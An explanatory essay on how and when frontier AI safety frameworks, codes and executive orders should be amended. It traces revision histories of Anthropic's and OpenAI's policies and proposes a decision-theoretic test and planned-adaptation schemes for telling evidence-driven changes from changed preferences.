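# When and how frontier AI safety rules should be amended in response to new evidence

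## What frontier AI safety rules are and why they keep changing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI safety rule is a requirement in a company policy, code or law that is meant to prevent severe harm from these models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or loss of human control over an AI system. These rules are recent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a company safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. Since then, the texts have changed so often that a citation is of little use without a version number.

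These rules appear in safety frameworks, codes of practice and statutes. In a safety framework, the oldest of the three, a developer publishes which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twenty companies have promised to write one, sixteen of them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Developers choose whether to sign codes of practice. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always another tier to watch for. Among statutes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks.

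The three are linked. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Where a statute requires a developer to comply with its own framework, amending the framework also changes the developer's legal obligations. Most of the worked examples come from company frameworks because these have the longest record of revision.

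### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as security, access limits or monitoring.

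One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Testing this directly would mean letting people build weapons, so the evidence is indirect. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR describes trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions. Once a model crosses the threshold, safeguards are required. Anthropic's, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on who may use the model without those filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security for the model's weights (the numbers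 that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without filters).

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability that determine when safeguards are required. A model at the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

A rule-maker can amend any part of this structure, but some amendments are much easier to spot than others. If a company raises a threshold, readers can see the change in the text. A change to the evaluation is less visible but can matter as much, because fewer models will be found to cross the same threshold if the test is weaker. In 2024 Anthropic removed two numerical requirements from its testing method. One was to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability during a test. The other was to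 keep a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic replaced them with general requirements, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. That may well be right, but the change also left outsiders with less to check.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but all twelve had provisions for updating the policy.

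### The record of revisions

The table gives the published history of the two frameworks discussed most often. Anthropic's dates come from the changelog in its current policy. OpenAI's entries begin with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and end with an announcement that Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

| Framework and version | Date | Change |
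|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | New thresholds and more flexible requirements |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | One threshold added, another split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Scope of the ASL-3 security standard revised |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded |
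| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Trustees' role in external review extended |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Automated-research threshold and reporting rules revised |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 18, 2023 | First version |
| Version 2 | April 15, 2025 | Capability levels and risk categories revised |
| Rewrite | August 2026 | Announced |

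Version 3.4 seems to have still been in force in mid-November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article whose byline also credits a bot, Zinner (2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than an August risk report. Another version may follow, because Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has taken new voluntary steps and hopes to formalise them over time.

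Revisions have become more frequent. Anthropic left the first version of its framework unchanged for almost thirteen months, then issued five versions between late February and early July 2026. Both companies had said to expect revisions, and both call their frameworks living documents, as OpenAI has since its first edition. Following a single threshold helps explain why one particular sentence should need rewriting repeatedly, which the general speed of AI progress doesn't explain.

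The threshold for automated research is meant to identify when AI systems start to speed up AI development dramatically. Five of Anthropic's eight revisions affected it. Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for AI that advances AI development, version 2.1 split it into two levels, and version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers then noticed that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and that doubling productivity need not double progress. Version 3.1 specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

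A rule's threshold can depend heavily on how its wording is interpreted. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The gains multiply, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. In Anthropic's current text, "double the rate of progress" means reaching roughly that 81-fold gain in a single year. A reader who simply doubled the 9 would put the threshold at 18.

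It was still unclear whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed flat because other sources of progress were drying up. Under Version 3.4, it would not. Anthropic presents this as a better statement of what it had meant all along, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone who thought the earlier wording covered this case will see the new rule as less demanding.

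Tightening a rule means making it demand more protection than before, and loosening it means making it demand less. A single version can do both, so each clause has to be judged separately. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose when it has redacted something from a public risk report, which tightens the policy slightly, since the company's previous report had already done so. The same version loosens the policy by letting the company show the fully unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, where it previously had to share it with all staff who held regular clearance.

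### What counts as an amendment

An amendment changes the text of a rule. Several other things can change what a developer does without changing the text, and people often confuse them.

Interpreting a rule means deciding what its words mean or whether a case falls under them. Anthropic would have been interpreting its rule in 2026 if it had answered readers by saying which meaning of "two years of progress into one" it intended. Instead, it rewrote the sentence. That was an amendment, even if a clarifying one, because nobody could hold the company to the other reading afterward.

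The answer to whether a company has met a threshold can also change. For Anthropic's automated-research threshold it did so within months, apparently without any change to the policy's wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it. He also quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic says it has now met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

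An exception suspends a rule for a particular case without changing the rule itself. For example, Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests apply to users in general, but its policy allows exemptions for trusted users. A provision that permits departures from a rule under stated conditions is called an escape clause, and without one, an exception is hard to distinguish from a breach.

Breaking a rule means failing to do what the text requires. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still lists shortfalls it reported in October 2024, after the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with ones it considered better, and it conceded that the policy could be read as requiring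 an amendment first. Under that reading, the replacement was a breach rather than ordinary interpretation. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

Repeal removes a requirement altogether. The repeal of a whole statute is easy to see, but a single provision is usually repealed within an amendment to something larger. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment, at its lower security level, to guard against distillation (training a copy of a model on its outputs), and version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause development if safeguards were not ready. Sometimes a risk removed from one document is covered in others. OpenAI took persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Whether that loosened OpenAI's rules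 depends on what those other documents require and how easily the company can change them.

### Three reasons for a change

Amendments also differ in why the rule-maker makes them. An evidence-driven change follows from new beliefs about the risk or about how the rule works, as when a town council lowers a speed limit because crash records show that a bend is more dangerous than previously thought. A circumstance-driven change follows from a change in the world the rule acts on, such as in costs, available techniques or what others do, as when the council lowers the limit because a school has opened beside the road. A preference-driven change happens when the rule-maker weighs the same outcomes differently, as when a newly elected council, with the same road and crash records, raises the limit because it cares more about journey times than the old council did.

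Anthropic's changelog has fairly clear examples of the first two. In 2024 the company stopped treating a certain level of autonomous ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards because it had come to believe that the level did not warrant them, which is a change in belief about risk. In 2026 it narrowed the circulation of unredacted reports, and one reason it gave was its growth in staff, which is a change in circumstance. The company does not cite a change in how it weighs the same outcomes in any entry. Its preferences may never have changed, but this is also the least comfortable reason to publish, and a company whose preferences had shifted could nearly always cite new evidence or a new circumstance instead.

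Safety rules can fail by changing too little or too easily. A rule that never changes goes out of date. Tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or hold back models that are far from dangerous, and Anthropic gave both as reasons for dropping such tests in 2024. But a threshold is set early to constrain the developer later, when it would rather continue. If the developer can rewrite the threshold whenever that happens, the rule protects no one.

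The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. After completing the evaluations three days late, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six in the next version of its policy, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is plausible, and the company disclosed the lapse itself, which counts in its favour. But a company that merely found the deadline a nuisance could have given the same explanation and made the same amendment.

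Rule-makers can reduce the difficulty by committing themselves beforehand. A trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that obliges them to review a rule. Since version 2.1 of its policy, for example, Anthropic had promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. Planned adaptation goes further by building into the rule a way to collect evidence about it and a duty to revise it in light of that evidence. Neither determines what the revision will say. Anthropic now publishes safety goals alongside its policy and says it will try to avoid making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Whether a weaker goal is consistent with that aim depends on why the company weakened it, but readers see only the new text and whatever reason the company chose to give.

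## Telling new evidence, changed circumstances and changed preferences apart

A reader who can't tell whether a published reason is the real one can often still check whether it would be enough to support the amendment. If it wouldn't be, something else must have contributed. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, helps with this check because it treats evidence, circumstances and preferences as separate parts of one calculation.

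### The choice of a rule as a calculation

Suppose a rule-maker is choosing from a set of feasible rules, R. It doesn't know which state of the world, s, is the true one: a new model may be able to help a novice build a weapon, or it may not. Given its evidence, E, the rule-maker assigns each state a probability, p(s|E). Each rule r leads to some outcome in each state, o(r, s), such as a late release and no attack. Finally, the rule-maker puts a value, u, on each outcome. These values are its weights, and they express how much it minds a late release compared with an attack. The expected value of a rule is the average value of its outcomes, with likelier states counting for more:

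V(r) = Σ p(s|E) × u(o(r, s)), added up over every state s

The rule-maker should choose the feasible rule with the highest V. New evidence changes p, new preferences change u, and new circumstances change R or o. For example, if someone invents a cheaper filter, R gains a new member. If attackers learn to get round the old filter, o changes because the same rule now produces worse outcomes.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) summarises the standard account, in which someone who receives new information updates her probabilities and then chooses again by expected value. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) extends this to information that contradicts what she believed. She moves to the nearest belief that fits the information and keeps the same attitude to risk. So a rule-maker who attributes an amendment to new evidence is claiming that the new probabilities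 would have led to the new rule even under the old preferences, and others can test that claim.

For the purposes of the rule, u has changed if a developer accepts more risk than before for the same month's head start, even if it sincerely believes its values haven't changed. Someone judging an amendment doesn't need to settle whether people's preferences really change, or how. Some economists would say they never do. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice have no room for genuine preference change, and build one that does. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) compares three explanations of why someone's choices shift. In the first, only her information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can her fundamental desires.

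New evidence and changed circumstances are harder to tell apart, because rule-makers learn about changed circumstances through evidence. One test is whether the fact was already true when they made the rule. If a filter never stopped more than a fifth of attacks and testers have only now noticed, that is new evidence, and the rule was based on a mistake that may also affect other rules. If the filter once stopped half of attacks but attackers have since adapted, circumstances have changed, and a rule that was sound is now out of date.

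Changed circumstances and changed preferences can look the same when the rule-maker states costs in money. Suppose a company says that a month's delay now costs it twice as much. If its monthly revenue has doubled, its circumstances have changed. If a delay would still lose it the same revenue and make its users wait just as long for the same benefits, but the company now minds the loss and the wait twice as much, its preferences have changed.

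### The four-cell test

Suppose a safeguard would avert half of a $100 billion harm. The rule-maker initially puts the probability of the harm at 0.2%, so the safeguard's expected benefit is 0.002 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $100 million. The safeguard would also delay a model's release, and the rule-maker values the cost of that delay at $50 million. The benefit is larger than the cost, so the rule-maker adopts the safeguard.

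Later it proposes to remove the safeguard, saying that the risk has fallen. One can test this by evaluating the removal under each combination of old or new evidence and old or new weights, using today's circumstances in all four cases. If removal is already the better choice under the old evidence and old weights, changed circumstances alone justify it. This would be the case if attackers had adapted and the safeguard now averted only a fifth of the harm (a benefit of $40 million).

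The table shows three cases in which circumstances stay the same. Each cell gives the safeguard's expected benefit and its cost, in millions of dollars.

| Case | Old evidence, old weights | New evidence, old weights | Old evidence, new weights | New evidence, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Probability falls to 0.08%; delay still valued at $50 million | 100 against 50: keep | 40 against 50: remove | 100 against 50: keep | 40 against 50: remove |
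| (b) Probability falls to 0.15%; same delay now valued at $100 million | 100 against 50: keep | 75 against 50: keep | 100 against 100: tie | 75 against 100: remove |
| (c) Probability falls to 0.15%; same delay now valued at $80 million | 100 against 50: keep | 75 against 50: keep | 100 against 80: keep | 75 against 80: remove |

In case (a), the new evidence alone justifies removing the safeguard. Under the old weights, the safeguard is worth keeping only if the probability is above 0.1%, and the new estimate is below that.

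In case (b), the rule-maker could truthfully announce that the probability has fallen by a quarter. But it is still above 0.1%, so somebody with the old weights would keep the safeguard. The rule-maker removes it because of the new weights. Under the old evidence, these weights produce a tie between the expected harm averted and the cost of delay, which is enough for removal if a safeguard has to avert more than it costs. If the rule-maker had valued the delay at even slightly more than $100 million, the new weights would justify removal under the old evidence without a rule for ties.

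Case (c) is probably the most interesting, because the two changes suffice only together. A rule-maker that cites only the fall in risk gives a true and necessary reason, but it still has to defend the extra $30 million it now attaches to the same delay.

In case (c), the net value of the safeguard drops by $55 million, of which $25 million comes from the evidence and $30 million from the weights. If the rule-maker's weight on the harm changes, however, the split depends on which change is applied first, because probability and harm multiply. Suppose the probability falls from 0.2% to 0.15% and the rule-maker now counts the harm as $80 billion instead of $100 billion. The benefit falls from $100 million to $60 million. Applying the evidence first attributes $25 million of that drop to the evidence, while applying the weights first attributes $20 million to it. Neither order is the correct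 one, so it is better to publish all four cells than a percentage.

Real rule-makers can't trust even the first digit of a figure like 0.2%, and the verdict in this example depends entirely on whether the new probability is above or below 0.1%. How sure they need to be is a question about standards of evidence. Even without good numbers, though, rule-makers can answer the question in the second cell, which is whether this finding would have changed their minds if they still minded the delay only as much as they did when they wrote the rule.

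### What defeats the test

The test depends on the rule-maker entering its beliefs under p and its values under u, and it can get this wrong in several ways, deliberately or not.

Words like "substantial" and "acceptable" contain a judgement about how much risk is worth taking, so a rule-maker can change that judgement by changing a technical definition and present the result as a technical improvement. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found an example at Google DeepMind. One of its thresholds had referred to AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress relative to the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to historical rates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. This doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since doubling may have been a poor benchmark. But without a number, the company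 will have to decide later how much acceleration is too much, and by then it will know how the answer affects its own interests. The sign that a definition hides a change in the judgement about risk is that the same model, with the same test results, would be classified differently under the old and new versions.

Changing a single verb can have a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, changed "would" to "may" in its commitments between the February and August versions of its framework. Such a change can be explained without any finding about risk, and it leaves the company free to apply whatever priorities it has when the time comes.

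Selective search is harder to catch, because every piece of evidence can be genuine. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test. If a developer runs five independent tests, there is a 67% chance that at least one will look safe, and a reader who sees only that one will lower p much too far. The choice of what to study also matters. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models how an agent chooses what to learn before making a decision, knowing that his preferences may change in between. In the version with a researcher and several possible decision-makers, all of them would make the same decision if nobody learned anything new, so whoever plans the research has a lot of influence over what they decide. The sign of selective search is research that could hardly have counted against the amendment, such as five studies of what a safeguard costs and none of what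 it prevents.

Sometimes p changes without new evidence. A new chief executive or minister may read the file that led her predecessor to estimate 0.2% and estimate 0.08% instead. Her estimate could be the better one, but it differs because she has different priors (the beliefs she held before seeing the file). Bradley's second model separates this kind of disagreement from new information. If she records her estimate as "new evidence", the test will wrongly return case (a). The sign of such a disagreement is that the estimate changed when the official did and she can't name a finding her predecessor lacked. It also helps to ask her what she would have decided on the day the rule was made. If she would have opposed it then, she shouldn't say that later events have made it outdated.

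Rule-makers also often give several reasons for one change. This is natural, since most decisions have several causes, but it makes the amendment hard to argue with. A critic who refutes the first reason hears about the second. The sign is that the rule-maker never says which of its reasons would be enough, and doesn't propose to restore the old rule when one of them turns out to be false. The remedy is to run the test again with each reason left out in turn. (Courts that review government agencies have their own tests for pretext.)

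Conversely, developers sometimes give one general explanation for dozens of changes. Zhu traced 392 material changes across eight revisions for which the developer gave some explanation. In those explanations, developers left out 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% only vaguely, naming a type of commitment without saying what had happened to it. Of the changes that weakened a commitment, 70% were left out or mentioned vaguely, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no other person coded the changes independently. The 30% figure is more reliable than the others because repeat codings differed mostly over which changes were announced vaguely, and much less over which went unmentioned.

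Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the largest revision in the set. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened the commitments that bound it regardless of what others did, but it didn't mention 27 of the changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Nobody can apply the four-cell test to a change they haven't noticed, so anyone judging an amendment has to begin by comparing the old and new texts.

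### When to reopen a settled rule

The test assumes that the rule-maker may recalculate whenever somebody proposes an amendment. Philosophers of intention have asked whether recalculating is always rational.

Michael Bratman argues that people couldn't get much done if they reopened every plan whenever a doubt occurred to them, because they have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with one another. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he describes resistance to reconsidering plans as largely a matter of habit, and he judges these habits partly by their consequences. He also limits the argument to avoid "rule-worship", or keeping to a rule just because it is the rule.

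Temptation makes the problem harder. In Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Ann likes to read after dinner and knows that a second beer will spoil her concentration. Before dinner she would rather have one beer and read, but after the first beer she would rather have the second. *Resolution and Resolve* restates the example and notes that she doesn't experience the new preference as a compulsion. She now ranks her options differently, so her u has changed.

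Bratman proposes, roughly, that Ann should keep her plan if she would later regret abandoning it and be glad to have kept it. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains why Bratman rejects two simpler answers. No plan could hold against a temptation if Ann always acted on her current ranking, and she could never respond to a change in her values if she carried out every plan that was worth adopting.

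This doesn't work well for rare catastrophes. If the probability of harm is 0.2%, a rule-maker that drops its safeguard will see no harm in 998 cases out of 1,000, and in most of those it will be glad it avoided the delay. So for frontier AI rules it is more useful to look at what the rule-maker expected when it made the rule.

Richard Holton takes this approach. In his 2004 paper "Rational Resolve", a resolution is a special kind of intention, one that a person forms in order to withstand a desire she expects to have later. Most intentions aren't resolutions. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of deciding to make pizza for dinner instead of pasta. Someone who resolves in August to swim every morning through the winter knows that some mornings will be cold. When a cold morning comes, she learns nothing that she hadn't already taken into account, so she has no reason to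 reopen the question. An ear infection might give her one, because she didn't plan for it, and so might discovering that she had been wrong about the benefits of swimming.

In the calculation, a foreseen temptation isn't new evidence, because E already included the prediction of it. It is a change in u of the kind the resolution was meant to withstand. If a developer resolves not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, it can predict that it will one day have such a model, a launch date and impatient customers. Their arrival doesn't justify reopening the rule, though learning that the threshold was never a good indicator of danger could.

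In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) distinguishes two principles about forming intentions. The weak principle is that you shouldn't form an intention if you believe that, when the time comes, you should reconsider and change it. The strong principle is that you shouldn't form an intention if you believe that you should change it *if* you were to reconsider it. Holton accepts the weak principle and rejects the strong one. A developer considering a promise to pause in 2023 might foresee that, if it reopened the promise in 2026 with rivals close behind, it would find a persuasive case for dropping it. Under the strong principle, it shouldn't make the promise. Under the weak one, it could reasonably make it, provided it also had good reason not to reopen the promise under that sort of pressure. On this view, a rule-maker has to justify reopening a rule before it argues about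 what the rule should now require.

Holton pairs each resolution with a second intention not to let temptation sway it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the resolution.

Hinchman (2017) raises the more basic question of why the earlier self's view should count at all when the present self has to act. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests one answer. When the present self wants to give in and the earlier self thought it shouldn't, their disagreement is itself a reason for the present self to doubt its judgement.

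### Whether institutions can make resolutions

Institutions' temptations are at least as predictable as Ann's. A company that writes a threshold years before any model reaches it is much like the swimmer in August. *How Temptation Works* describes two ways of giving in, revising a decision unreasonably and violating it without revising it. These correspond to amending a rule and breaking it. Amending can do more lasting damage, because a company that breaks its rule still has the rule, and others can hold the breach against it.

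The objection to Holton's second intention applies to institutions too, because a board that can amend a safety rule can usually also amend the rule about amendments. But an institution can give the decision to somebody who doesn't feel the temptation, which Ann mostly can't do. Economists study this arrangement in models of commitment.

The analogy is weaker where membership changes. Ann is the same person before and after her first beer, whereas a company's board may have nobody left on it who voted for the original rule. Hinchman's question is then more pressing, because the present members could ask why strangers should bind them. One reason is that they have inherited the promise's benefits along with its burdens, including the trust of customers and regulators who relied on it. The argument from disagreement works better for institutions than for individuals, because the earlier board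 consisted of other people, who may have been just as competent and had no launch waiting. Their disagreement gives the present board a reason to distrust its own enthusiasm for a change, but the board isn't obliged to defer to them, particularly if it knows much more than they did.

Mandates can change as well, and the analogy may then fail altogether. Voters sometimes elect a government because its priorities differ from the last one's, and it would be odd to say that such a government has given in to temptation when it changes the rules. A company that decides in the middle of a launch that it cares more about speed has no comparable justification. Holton's argument therefore applies best to an institution that has kept its mandate and is under the pressure it predicted, as is the case with most company frameworks. It applies least well to a government that has just won an election on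 the issue.

### An openly political change: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required developers of certain powerful models to share safety test results with the government, as Defense One (2024) reported. At a rally in Iowa that December, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its platform the following July.

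On his first day in office, President Trump kept his promise to revoke the AI order. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 earlier presidential actions, of which the AI order was the 59th. The new order's statement of purpose covers inflation, diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI. A White House fact sheet published three days later, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), credits the revocation to a second order, signed the same day as the fact sheet. The president's letter to Congress, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked the AI order.

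The second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), gave the reasons. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed officials to identify any action taken under Biden's order that might conflict with or obstruct that policy. It didn't require them to assess whether those actions had reduced any risk.

The timing rules out most evidence-based explanations. Trump promised to revoke the order within about two months of Biden's signature, when it had hardly had time to produce results. But the White House called the old requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" in its fact sheet, and how much of a burden they imposed is a question of fact, even though it gave no figures. Somebody who shared Biden's values but estimated a much higher burden could also have opposed the order from the start. The revocation therefore probably reflected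 different priors as well as different values, but it is still a clear case because nobody claimed to have discovered anything.

In June 2026, by contrast, the same president signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of a model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. The stated weights had hardly changed. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes the new order's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". New evidence with roughly the old weights therefore led to somewhat more protection, which is the second cell of the test. An earlier draft gave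 the government 90 days, but officials cut this to 30 within weeks, after industry objected. Neither account reports any new finding about the danger in between, so this cut seems to reflect costs and how officials weighed them.

One argument that the revocation was legitimate is that evidence can't determine how much risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. In a democracy, voters make that choice, and they can choose differently from one election to the next. Likewise, if the public becomes less willing to tolerate a risk, it can reasonably demand stricter rules without first proving that the danger has grown. Requiring new evidence for every amendment would also encourage rule-makers to manufacture it, and presenting a preference as evidence damages the public record more than stating it openly.

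Another argument is procedural. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House shouldn't have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". If he is right, there was little reason for an order that no legislature had approved to outlast the president who signed it. The same applies to any order a later president issues in its place.

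However, declaring a change doesn't make it wise. Ann will regret the second beer even if she announces that she now prefers it. Other people also plan around a rule, and here they had little warning of what would replace it. Fortune (2025) quotes the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, as saying that agencies had already frozen work begun under the old order, while the plan for a new policy wasn't due for 180 days. The electoral mandate for the repeal was also weak, because voters approved it as part of a large package. The platform had two sentences on AI, neither of which mentioned safety testing, and Fortune (2024) noted during the campaign that AI was not yet a top concern for voters.

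These objections are more about whether the president's decision was good than whether he was entitled to make it. He had said what he would do, and he used the same kind of instrument that had created the rule. A company that loosens its framework because it has come to care more about speed can be as open as he was, but it is harder for it to claim the same authority. Its directors can agree to risk the company's money, but most of the people whom a biological weapon or a large cyberattack would harm have no vote on the board.

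## Setting the terms of amendment in advance

A rule-maker can decide more honestly what would justify changing a rule when it writes the rule than when it later wants to change it, because it doesn't yet know which findings it will be tempted to overemphasize. Planned adaptation does this systematically. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term only where a rule-maker has committed in advance to re-evaluate the rule from scratch and someone systematically gathers new facts for that purpose. A promise to "review this policy regularly" meets at most the first of these conditions.

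### Writing the plan

Suppose a developer decides to release models above a certain level only with a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. To plan for revision, it begins by writing down its assumptions about the risk and the filter. The developer needs to track only the assumptions that would lead it to change the rule if they proved false.

Next, the plan names an observation that would undermine each assumption. This is probably the hardest step, and if the observation is vague, people will argue later about whether it has occurred. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government guidance that asks for risk thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The same standard suits the assumptions behind a rule. For example, "Outside testers get past the filter in more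 than 10% of attempts" is much better than "Evidence that the filter is ineffective", provided the plan also specifies who the testers are and how hard they must try.

The developer then assigns someone to collect each observation and pays for the work. It sets a date for reviewing the whole rule, names the events that would trigger an earlier review, and says who may change which parts. The table shows part of such a plan, with invented figures.

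| Assumption | What would undermine it | Who looks, and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfiltered model helps novices much more than a search engine does | A trial in which novices with a search engine do about as well | An outside laboratory, every year | The board reviews whether to keep the filter |
| The filter stops at least 90% of attempts to get round it | Testers succeed in more than 10% of attempts | Outside testers, every quarter | Extra access limits apply at once, until the filter passes again |
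| The filter blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless questions | A higher rate for two months running | Product staff, every month | Safety staff may retune the filter if it still stops 90% of attempts |
| No cheaper safeguard protects as well | A published test of one that does | Safety researchers, every year | The board may approve a substitute |

Product staff are well placed to count the filter's false alarms because they hear the complaints. But the plan has outsiders measure what the filter prevents, because a team that wants its launch to go ahead has little reason to look hard for weaknesses. The plan also lets safety staff retune the filter without going to the board, within a limit that stops them from gradually making it ineffective.

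Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study adaptive regulation, distinguish discretionary from automatic adjustment. Under discretionary adjustment, new information leads to a review, and someone then decides what to do, as in the trial with novices. Under automatic adjustment, the rule-maker decides on the change to the requirement in advance, and it takes effect when a specified result is observed, such as the filter failing its test.

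Automatic adjustment is quick and leaves little room for lobbying at the time of the change. But it only works for changes that the rule-maker foresaw and knew how to measure, and it creates an incentive to manipulate the measurement. A company that faces new limits at 10% has a reason to hire testers who will find 9%. Discretionary adjustment handles unforeseen changes better, but whoever decides can act on new preferences as well as new facts. It therefore makes sense to automate adjustments where the measure is hard to manipulate and the right response is fairly obvious, and to leave the rest to review.

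### How seldom regulators do this

McCray and colleagues searched US federal regulation, mostly in health, safety and the environment, for examples of planned adaptation. They found 32 initiatives that reportedly involved revising existing rules, then checked whether anyone had carried out each one and whether it had led to substantive changes. More than half failed this check. Six of the failures were policies that promised reviews every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had happened.

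Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without gathering new evidence about their effects. Others had gathered evidence but had not changed rules. The highway safety agency, for example, had published a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but the staff interviewed knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule. Only five initiatives met both conditions, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

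Five out of 32 is better read as evidence that a review is easy to promise than as a success rate for planned adaptation, because the researchers gathered their candidates informally and many of the programmes had never aimed to meet both conditions. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to re-examine their rules. Only Bush's 1992 order, which gave them 90 days, left a public account of the results, and an economist who had advised on the reforms found it hard to name specific changes it had produced.

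The air-quality programme is a working example of setting the terms of amendment in advance. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency's research staff summarise the science, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. The EPA has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits produced court orders. Even so, the reviews have relaxed some standards and tightened others. They have also changed which airborne particles the agency regulates. Officials once worried mainly about visible smoke, but after studies linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, the EPA moved its standard to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5. Congress also funded extra research, which became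 a ten-year programme to inform future reviews.

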